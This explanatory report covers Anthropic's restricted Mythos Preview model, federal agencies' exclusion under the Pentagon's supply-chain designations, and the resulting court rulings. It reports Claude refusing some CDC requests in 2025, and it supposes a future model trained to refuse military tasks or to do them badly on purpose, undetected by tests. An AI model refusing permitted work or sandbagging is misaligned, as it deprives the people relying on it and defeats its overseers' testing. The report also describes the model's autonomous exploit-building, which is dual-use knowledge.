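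### Why Anthropic kept it from the public

Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write working exploits for them, which made it useful to both defenders and attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw before it can be fixed, and a working exploit is the best way to convince the developer that the flaw is real and matters. Attackers need the same two things. Using the model took little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

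Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting its release. They were most worried that it could combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the code change shows where the flaw was and every computer without the update remains open to attack. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. Mythos Preview could do this without human help, given only the flaw's public reference number and the code change that fixed it. In one case, it took less than a day and cost under $2,000 to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

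Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compared the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers somewhat, but defenders now rely on them. In the short term, though, they thought attackers might gain more if AI companies released their models carelessly.

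Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced a programme of that name with 11 other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access to Mythos Preview, which they could use to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June, the programme had grown to about 200 organisations.

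No federal agency was among the launch partners, although Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

### What exclusion cost the agencies

An agency without Mythos Preview still benefited from Project Glasswing because it received patches for the software it used from Microsoft, Apple and Cisco. But those companies could not search the software an agency had written for itself, or test how it had connected its own systems. The agency or its contractors needed the model to do that. They also needed to install patches faster than before, because attackers could now turn a patch into an attack within a day.

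The value of early access also shrinks with time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to reach the cyber abilities of the leading closed models. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon such a model would equal Mythos Preview, which had been an unusually large step. If the delay for Mythos Preview was similar, however, an agency without access for six months could lose most or all of its head start.

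By the end of April, agencies that could not use Anthropic had a strong alternative in GPT-5.5, which came from a company under no ban. It was weaker than Mythos at building exploits, so an agency relying on it might have had to spend more time checking which reported flaws were real, but that was a smaller loss than having no such model.

An agency needed Anthropic's approval as well as the government's permission, because Anthropic decided who received Mythos Preview. An agency that wanted it therefore had to be on good terms with a company whose staff the president had called "Leftwing nut jobs" a few weeks earlier.

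### Signs of a change in April

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published in early May, called Mythos the first model to "trigger panic." It described a White House that had taken office determined to leave AI companies alone but was now considering whether to vet their models. The evidence for what the government did in April is uneven.

In the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin relied on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. She wrote that Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview. It later gave access to "government partners", whom she did not name. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers, and stayed in frequent contact with agencies about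 how to use the model. This is Anthropic's account, but Lin listed it among the undisputed facts.

The same declaration describes a meeting on 17 April at which Amodei and "senior White House officials" discussed "opportunities for collaboration" involving Mythos. It calls the talks "productive and constructive". The officials were reportedly Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though Lin's ruling names neither. Bessent's presence would be striking, since he had announced the Treasury's break with Anthropic less than seven weeks earlier.

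Lin also mentioned that OMB had begun preparing protocols to let agencies use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had started to deploy it. She cited news reports rather than testimony or agency records, so her ruling does not independently confirm these claims. If the reports were right, the National Security Agency's use is harder to explain than NASA's, because the Section 4713 designation still applied to that agency. Lin did not say what legal basis it could have had for using the model, or what either agency did with it.

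In the week after the White House meeting, Trump told CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up" and could "be of great use", according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use*. In February he had written that the government did not need or want the company's technology. The interview made it easier for officials to deal with Anthropic without seeming to defy him, though it did not withdraw his February order.

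That same week, the retired general Paul Nakasone criticised the designation at a national security event in Nashville. He had led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, but no longer spoke for either. "I don't think it was accurate that Anthropic is a supply chain risk," he told reporters, adding that he was uncomfortable that the government was not using part of the nation's capability. Nakasone sits on the board of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for government work and stood to gain from its rival's exclusion. His criticism therefore did not serve OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, though any AI company has reason to dislike a precedent that could one day apply to it.

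Serving military leaders gave no sign of moving closer to Anthropic's position on the issues behind the dispute. At the same event, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do".

Lin thought the interest in Mythos undermined the government's case. If officials believed Anthropic might sabotage its models, she reasoned, they would not be discussing how to use the newest one in sensitive work. The government submitted no evidence to explain why it would discuss this despite such a concern.

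One possible explanation is that searching for flaws requires less trust in the supplier than planning a military operation does. An agency can run the model on an isolated computer, as Anthropic's researchers did, and check each reported flaw by seeing whether the program crashes. But this explanation is only partial, because the agency cannot easily check for flaws that the model found and did not report, and a saboteur would want to hide those. The White House and the Pentagon may instead have simply disagreed about Anthropic.

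## What the White House was reported to be drafting

Axios reported on 28 April that key people at the Pentagon were "dug in" against Anthropic, while others involved thought the fight had been counterproductive and wanted a way out. It also reported that the White House was working on documents that could bring the company's models back into government.

### The report and the White House's reply

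Axios described two documents. One was guidance that would let agencies "get around" the supply-chain risk designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, including Mythos. The other was a draft "executive action", a loose term for the orders and memoranda a president signs. It covered several aspects of the government's use of AI. Two sources said it could also give the administration a way to "dial down" its fight with Anthropic.

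One source called the effort a way to "save face and bring em back in". That description fits a general document on AI, which could let agencies return to Anthropic without Trump or Hegseth having to admit a mistake. But it is one person's account of other people's motives.

The White House was also meeting companies from various industries that week to hear their views on the executive action and on how best to deploy Mythos. The meetings included "table reads" of possible guidance, in which participants presumably went through possible wording to see how it would work in practice. Axios wrote that this guidance could "walk back" OMB's directive against using Anthropic.

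The White House replied that it was working across government and industry, including with "frontier AI labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. It said "any policy announcement will come directly from the President" and that anything else was "pure speculation". Trump had not yet announced a policy, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied that a draft existed. Anthropic declined to comment.

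Axios' page is dated 29 April, but the story came out on Tuesday 28 April in Washington. In Reuters' first version, datelined 28 April, Chandni Shah wrote that Axios had reported the news "on Tuesday". The market news service Newsquawk posted its headline, *The White House is developing guidance* (2026), at 01:53 on 29 April without giving a time zone. If that was London time, it was 8:53 pm on Tuesday in Washington.

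### How strong the evidence was

Axios' claims did not all have the same support. Nextgov/FCW, a news site that covers federal technology, found two anonymous sources of its own after the Axios story appeared, and they backed up the main points:

| Claim | Axios' source | Nextgov/FCW's source |
|---|---|---|
| The White House was developing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic | "Sources familiar with the matter", number not given | One person in the industry |
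| A wider executive action on AI could also deal with Anthropic | Two sources | A second person, who described an executive order |
| The aim was to "save face" | One source | None |
| Companies took part in table reads | None cited | None |
| The guidance could reverse OMB's instruction | None cited | None |
| Officials disagreed about whether to continue the fight | "Multiple sources" | None |

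This is reasonable evidence that drafting was under way, though weaker than a count of four or more sources suggests, because the two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. Nextgov/FCW's industry source, for example, could have attended the meetings that Axios described. Reuters added no sources and could not immediately verify the Axios report, so the many outlets that carried the Reuters version were all repeating Axios.

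Neither newsroom quoted the draft, named its author or gave a release date. They also did not report what legal authority it would use, whether it would apply to the Pentagon, or whether Hegseth had agreed to it. Axios did not report that the ban was about to end or that the Pentagon would drop its designation, though a reader could easily conclude either from the headlines.

The best-documented White House step had come two weeks earlier. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, emailed officials at Cabinet departments, including the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Pentagon, under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". Bloomberg News reviewed the email for a story that the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Barbaccia wrote that OMB was working on safeguards with AI companies and the intelligence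 community "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told officials to expect more information "in the coming weeks", but did not promise access or explain what the modified version would be.

Bloomberg treated the email as preparation for giving agencies the model, but OMB disputed that. On 17 April a spokesperson said there were no policy changes and "no OMB policy process happening on this issue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

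Eleven days later, Axios reported that the White House was testing possible guidance with companies. That report and the spokesperson's denial could both be true. The spokesperson was answering for OMB and described the position "as of now", and Amodei met Wiles and Bessent that same day. The drafting could have started after that meeting, or in another White House office. Still, the denial makes it unlikely that a policy was nearly finished by 28 April.

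Later events also suggest that the draft was at an early stage. On 5 May Axios still reported that the White House "is developing" the guidance, and called it "just the first step" in a broader change of policy on AI. OMB issued seven numbered memoranda between Trump's post and 24 June, on subjects from discount rates to encryption, and none of the titles on the White House list mentions Anthropic. But OMB can also instruct agencies less formally, as Barbaccia's email shows, so it could have sent guidance that is not on the list.

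### The legal forms it could have taken

The guidance could have withdrawn OMB's instruction, replaced it with a new OMB memorandum, come as an executive order, or granted some kind of waiver. Each would have helped different users, but none could have cancelled the designations by itself.

Both supply-chain laws leave designations to agency heads, so if Trump wanted these two withdrawn, Hegseth or an official acting for him would have to do it.

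#### Withdrawing OMB's instruction

OMB could have withdrawn its instruction with a single email. An agency that had avoided Claude because of that instruction would then have had one less reason to avoid it. If Lin's injunction also covered the agency, no order would have barred it from using Claude.

However, the injunction did not cover every agency. *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, lists 17 agencies bound by it, including the Treasury, GSA and the Pentagon, but omits seven Cabinet departments, among them Justice, Agriculture and Transportation. Trump's post would still have applied to those seven departments after OMB withdrew its instruction.

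OMB is not on the list either, which may explain how it could still have had an instruction to retract in late April, more than three weeks after the injunction took effect. The Pentagon's position would not have changed, because Hegseth had not relied on OMB when he made the designations.

#### A new OMB memorandum

A memorandum could have told agencies how to adopt Anthropic's models as well as permitting it. It could have built on a law that makes each agency head responsible for assessing supply-chain risk and for "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring" it, in the words of PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §1326*. The process might have gone like this:

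1. OMB tells agency heads to assess Anthropic's models themselves instead of relying on the Pentagon's finding.
2. It sets common safeguards, such as where Mythos may run and who may see the flaws it finds.
3. Each agency head weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it.
4. The agency buys access, directly or through another agency. If it buys through another agency, the one that provides the money normally makes the assessment.

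This would have suited the Treasury, which Bloomberg reported wanted to use Mythos to look for flaws in its software. It would also have protected cautious officials, who could have pointed to the memorandum if anyone asked why they were buying from a company the president had banned. But OMB is part of the president's office and could hardly have issued the memorandum against his wishes.

A memorandum telling agency heads to use their own judgement would have left the Pentagon's decision to its head, Hegseth, who had made the designations.

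#### An executive order replacing the Presidential Directive

Trump could have revoked his post of 27 February, told agencies they could use Anthropic's models on certain conditions, and left OMB to work out the details. This would have applied to every executive agency, including those the injunction did not cover, such as the Justice Department. It would also have stayed in force if a higher court had overturned Lin's order.

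Trump probably had the authority to tell agencies what to buy. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's argument that he had no authority to issue the original ban, although it found the ban unlawful for other reasons.

An order that dealt only with the Presidential Directive would have left both designations in place. The order could also have directed Hegseth to withdraw them. He would have had a strong reason to comply, since the president can dismiss him, but the designations would have remained in effect after Trump signed the order until Hegseth withdrew them.

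#### A waiver

Neither supply-chain law provides for a waiver, which would let someone "get around" a designation in a particular case while it stayed in force.

Section 4713 has no waiver provision like the one in Congress's 2022 ban on agencies buying certain semiconductor products, which takes effect in 2027. The text of that ban appears in the official notes to Section 4713 in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and three other Cabinet secretaries may waive the ban when critical national security interests require it. Any agency head may also waive it for up to two years at a time if no acceptable product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not compromise those interests. Whoever grants a waiver must explain it to Congress within 30 days.

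Two officials could have created exceptions by other means. Trump could have exempted a particular use from his own directive, for instance by letting civilian agencies use Mythos to find flaws in their software. The Treasury could then have used Mythos for that purpose, but its analysts would still have had no clear permission from him to use Claude to summarise reports.

Hegseth could have narrowed the designations to exclude Mythos or purchases by the National Security Agency. The emergency procedure he had used required him to consider Anthropic's reply afterwards, so he could have done this without appearing to give in. Neither Axios nor Nextgov/FCW reported that he was considering such a change.

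An agency may also have been able to get around the designation if Anthropic provided a model free of charge and without a contract, because there might then be no purchase from which to exclude the company. This could explain the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos, but nobody has publicly given it as the legal basis. The agency would still have needed an exemption from Davies's removal order.

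#### What "get around" could mean

The phrase does not quite fit a civilian agency such as the Treasury, which only had to get around the president's post and any instruction from OMB. The sources may have used "designation" as shorthand for the whole ban, as many people did. Or the guidance may have been meant to reassure civilian officials that the Pentagon's finding did not bind them. If it was meant to open the Pentagon's own purchasing to Anthropic, it needed Hegseth's cooperation and would have been a much bigger story than the one Axios reported.

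### What guidance could add to the injunction

By 28 April many civilian agencies could already use Claude. Mondaq (2026) reported that on 6 April the government told Lin it had instructed staff to stop carrying out the suspended measures, rescinded earlier guidance restricting Anthropic, and restored access to Anthropic's products. Agencies had also given their staff copies of the injunction, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). New guidance would therefore have changed less than the headlines implied, though it could still have mattered.

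The plan could have made access more secure. The injunction was temporary, and the government had appealed on 2 April. The government did not ask for an emergency suspension of Lin's order, so agencies were not about to lose access. But an agency planning to build a system around Claude over several years had to consider that the ban might return. A change of mind by the president could ease that worry more than a court order could.

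Guidance could also have encouraged officials who were free to use Anthropic but did not want to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) only "restores the status quo", so an agency head who remembered Trump's post might well have chosen another supplier until the White House clearly signaled that Anthropic was acceptable again.

Lin issued the injunction 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos, and it dealt with restoring products that agencies had used before. Agencies still needed to know which version of Mythos they would get, what safeguards it required and what to do with the flaws it found. Barbaccia's email suggests that OMB was working on such questions. Guidance on them might have been the most useful kind, even without the ban.

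White House guidance could do little at the Pentagon, because the Section 4713 designation remained in force after the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it. The White House also had a reason to wait. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the government's main brief was due on 6 May, with oral argument on 19 May. If the White House had published its guidance in the week after the Axios report, government lawyers would have had to defend the designation as necessary for national security just as the president welcomed the company back. They could have answered that civilian agencies do less sensitive work than the military, but Anthropic's lawyers would still have used the guidance against them.

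### Whether this was de-escalation

Reuters' first version kept Axios' phrase "dial down", but the longer version it issued the next day used "de-escalate". Many readers therefore learned of the draft as an attempt to "de-escalate" the dispute. The two terms mean nearly the same, but "de-escalate" sounds more like a settled policy, and Axios had said only that the executive action "could" have this effect.

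Relations between the White House and Anthropic showed signs of improving. Both sides had called the April meeting with Amodei productive. When CNBC asked Trump whether Anthropic might reach a deal with the Pentagon, he replied, "It's possible. We want the smartest people." Axios reported that some people at the Pentagon and at Anthropic expected the Pentagon to lift the designation eventually.

Axios did not know whether the steps under discussion would settle the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic or only make it easier for other agencies to work with the company. The second seems more likely given the legal position, because the White House could do a great deal for the Treasury or the Justice Department by itself, but it needed Hegseth's cooperation for the military, and his department was holding to its position.

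Lifting the designation would not have ended the dispute either. A source told Axios that the Pentagon was still using Claude under old terms that both sides considered too restrictive, and that it was not receiving the latest updates. To get newer models, it would have needed a new agreement, and the two sides would have had to return to the "all lawful uses" clause and the two limits. The source thought the negotiations could become contentious again.

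Events over the following months support a narrow reading of the report. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI that set up a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Eight days later, agency technology leaders still lacked clear White House direction on how to get and use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The Pentagon did not follow the White House's friendlier tone. In September, one of its top officials reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

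## Which parts of the ban the courts struck down and which they kept

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down most of the ban on 27 August 2026. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the part that matters most to the military, the Section 4713 designation. By late November the main measures stood like this:

| Measure | What the courts decided | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
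| Presidential Directive | Lin found it unlawful and ruled against the agencies that had carried it out | Those agencies may not enforce it; agencies outside the case have no court order to rely on |
| Hegseth Directive's ban on all business with Anthropic | The government conceded that it had no legal basis, and Lin struck it down | No effect |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin set it aside | No effect |
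| Section 4713 designation | The appeals court upheld it, 2–1 | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider |
| The Pentagon's March order to remove Claude | Lin found it unlawful | The Pentagon had already reissued it in April without the supply-chain label |

### Why there were two cases

Both designations rested largely on the same memorandum by Emil Michael, but Congress provided different routes for challenging them. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 can challenge the decision only in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit and must file within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). That court reviews the agency's decision without a trial judge ruling first.

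Section 3252 has no such rule. Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned agency decisions. It also challenged the two posts of 27 February there and argued that all three measures were unconstitutional. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

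Neither court could overrule the other, so Lin could not lift the Section 4713 designation, and the appeals court in Washington could not revive the one she struck down. Appeals of Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, and only the Supreme Court can overrule both appeals courts.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Lin found that Michael's 2 March memorandum contained the government's entire rationale for the Section 3252 designation. Much of it would apply to any AI company. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and so opaque that a supplier could make an unapproved change without the customer noticing. He also warned of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its maker introduces new data. The government later conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

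He based his case against Anthropic in particular on its conduct. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, "Anthropic seeks to grant itself an operational veto", which he thought was enough to meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. He also pointed to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (the numbers that determine how a model responds). The question an Anthropic executive had reportedly asked about the Maduro raid made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running.

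Michael based his claim that Anthropic wanted an approval role on a 4 December meeting. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, the worry is understandable, because an officer who has to call a supplier during an operation depends on the supplier's answer. The Pentagon could have avoided that problem by refusing to sign such a contract.

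In court, the government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is the clearest example in the record of Claude's training interfering with government work. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

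### Could Anthropic alter a model the Pentagon already had?

Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic answered Michael's claim that the company might disable or change Claude during a military operation with a declaration describing how the model reaches a Pentagon system:

1. Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
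3. The Pentagon approves the model and puts it to work. From then on the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
4. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests before the Pentagon decides whether to use it.

Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The monitor also cannot block a request or affect the model's answer.

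The government offered no evidence against this account, so the evidence in court indicated that Anthropic could not access a model the Pentagon was already using. The government also changed its position. On 17 March, Michael told Lin's court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he filed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risks of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

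New versions of Claude were a harder issue. An AI model soon falls behind its rivals, and Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their release. Anthropic decides how to train each version, so it could train a future Claude to refuse certain military tasks or, in theory, to do them badly on purpose.

The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a model that openly refused a common task, but they would be less likely to catch one that misbehaved only in a rare situation nobody had thought to test. The government did not support that argument in Lin's court with any evidence about its tests, and it did not claim to have found tampering when it audited the Anthropic technology it already had.

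Every AI supplier has this power over its next model, so the courts had to decide whether that power is legally a supply-chain risk, and whether Anthropic had given the Pentagon good reason to fear how the company would use it.

### Lin's rulings in California

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the two posts and the Section 3252 designation because she thought Anthropic was likely to win. Both sides then agreed that she could make a final ruling on the written record, as Lawfare's Roger Parloff noted. A judge can do this without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts.

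In her 59-page August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she found for Anthropic on free speech, its right to a hearing, and the Section 3252 designation.

#### Retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government did not contest that the measures would discourage speech, but argued that a disagreement over contract terms is not speech.

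Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic had been publicly discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, a matter of public concern. She relied on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth had announced the designation in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

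The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause without speaking publicly. It said Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after the refusal. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its work. She also found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

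She also noticed a problem with the government's argument. Its lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed that fear.

The courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this did not help the government, because its actions went far beyond ending a contract. Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from private companies, and both he and Trump had made a public example of it. When Lin asked at a hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop someone criticising the president, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

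#### The right to respond first

The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to give notice and listen to objections before it takes away something a person or company has a right to. Lin found that Anthropic had lost both its good name and its right to compete for federal work. The company estimated that the full ban would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction suspended the measures.

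Officials can sometimes act before hearing objections, as long as they hear them afterward. For example, they may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning because the group could otherwise move it. Lin saw no comparable urgency here, since Anthropic could not alter the models already in use and the Pentagon controlled when it would install a new one. A warning would also have let Anthropic easily correct Michael's misunderstanding of what it could do to a deployed model.

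Much of the case law she relied on came from the D.C. Circuit. Nine days earlier, that court had ruled that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese company, before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

#### Section 3252

Lin read Section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on its terms. If it did, the Pentagon could use the law against any company it found difficult.

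In her view, Anthropic's control over future versions did not change this, because many military software suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, and the government no longer argued that Anthropic had any special technical ability to do so. That left the Pentagon's lack of trust in the company, and she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting it of planning sabotage.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow required procedures. Hegseth wrote that no milder measure would work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not identify the alternatives he had considered, and neither did the rest of the record. The Pentagon broke its own regulations by relying on Michael's risk assessment. Hegseth had announced the decision on a Friday, and Michael's memorandum followed on the next business day. Lin concluded that officials had assembled the reasons to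 justify a decision already made.

Lin set the designation aside instead of sending it back to the Pentagon because of a finding that the law did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The Pentagon could have fixed the procedure by starting again, but that finding would have been harder to overcome.

#### What Anthropic lost, and which agencies the judgment covers

Anthropic lost one claim against every defendant, its argument that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown this, because a president who exceeds the powers Congress gave him does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had not sued under any particular purchasing law. She found the Presidential Directive unlawful because it was retaliation and came without a hearing. A later president, or Trump himself, might therefore be able to issue a similar order if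 it were not retaliatory and Anthropic received a hearing first.

The results for the agencies were as follows:

| Agencies | Free speech and due process | Claim that their orders lacked legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Anthropic won | Anthropic won |
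| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA, the Securities and Exchange Commission | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, because they had taken only interim steps |
| The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts, the Executive Office of the President | Anthropic lost | Anthropic lost |

Fourteen agencies thus lost on the constitutional claims.

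Lin left the exact terms of relief to a separate order, but she ruled that Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation and the Hegseth Directive set aside, and to a permanent injunction barring the agencies from carrying out the unlawful measures. She thought the injunction was necessary because setting aside the Pentagon's decisions would not stop agencies from enforcing the Presidential Directive again. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because it had complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm. As in March, she left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

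The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, objected the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy from Anthropic, but a weaker defence of the measures Lin struck down, which covered civilian agencies and private companies' unrelated business.

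### The D.C. Circuit's rulings in Washington

#### The refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the court decided the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

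That was a judgement about who would suffer more from a temporary order. The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, nevertheless called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). He also described it as a "stay", although the court had just refused to grant one.

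Meanwhile, Anthropic used its right to contest the designation inside the Pentagon. On 17 April, the day Amodei went to the White House, it asked the Pentagon to rescind the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. Hegseth refused on 3 June.

#### The argument of 19 May

Government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the judges that the main issue was trust. She spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had used the designation instead of a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Kelly Dunbar, arguing for Anthropic, answered that a customer who does not trust a supplier can stop buying from it. He said the designation added a permanent legal bar and the damage of being called a national security threat.

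Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on such a matter. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson thought the Pentagon had badly overreached. The judges split the same way four months later.

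#### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both the opinion and Henderson's dissent at length.

The case depended mostly on the meaning of two verbs in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it shapes how the model behaves, and if the model then will not do what the Pentagon asks, Anthropic has denied the Pentagon part of Claude's function. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

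This made Anthropic's access to deployed models much less important. When Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch", Katsas replied that it still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He therefore counted Anthropic's control over future versions as a risk under Section 4713, even though the company could not reach the version already in use.

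The majority also accepted that milder measures would not have worked. In its view, Hegseth could reasonably choose "a clean break" over a slow and expensive inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. This partly answers Dunbar's point, because ending the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from other companies' products.

Katsas held that any mistake in failing to give Anthropic notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth considered the reply and kept the designation. Because the reply had not changed his mind, Katsas reasoned, the company could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before he heard from Anthropic, and an official may find it harder to reverse such a decision than to decide differently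 in the first place.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim too. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, who was appointed by President George H. W. Bush, argued that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Judges often interpret a vague word in a list by the words around it, and "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that "manipulate" refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the law's history supported this reading because Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors", and she did not think it had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of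 restrictions" on its product.

The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that it could have required malice for all of them. "Extract data", another item on the list, can also describe an innocent act. But a law about threats to the supply chain is an odd place for a rule about licence terms, and the majority's definition of "manipulate" describes what every software company does to its own product.

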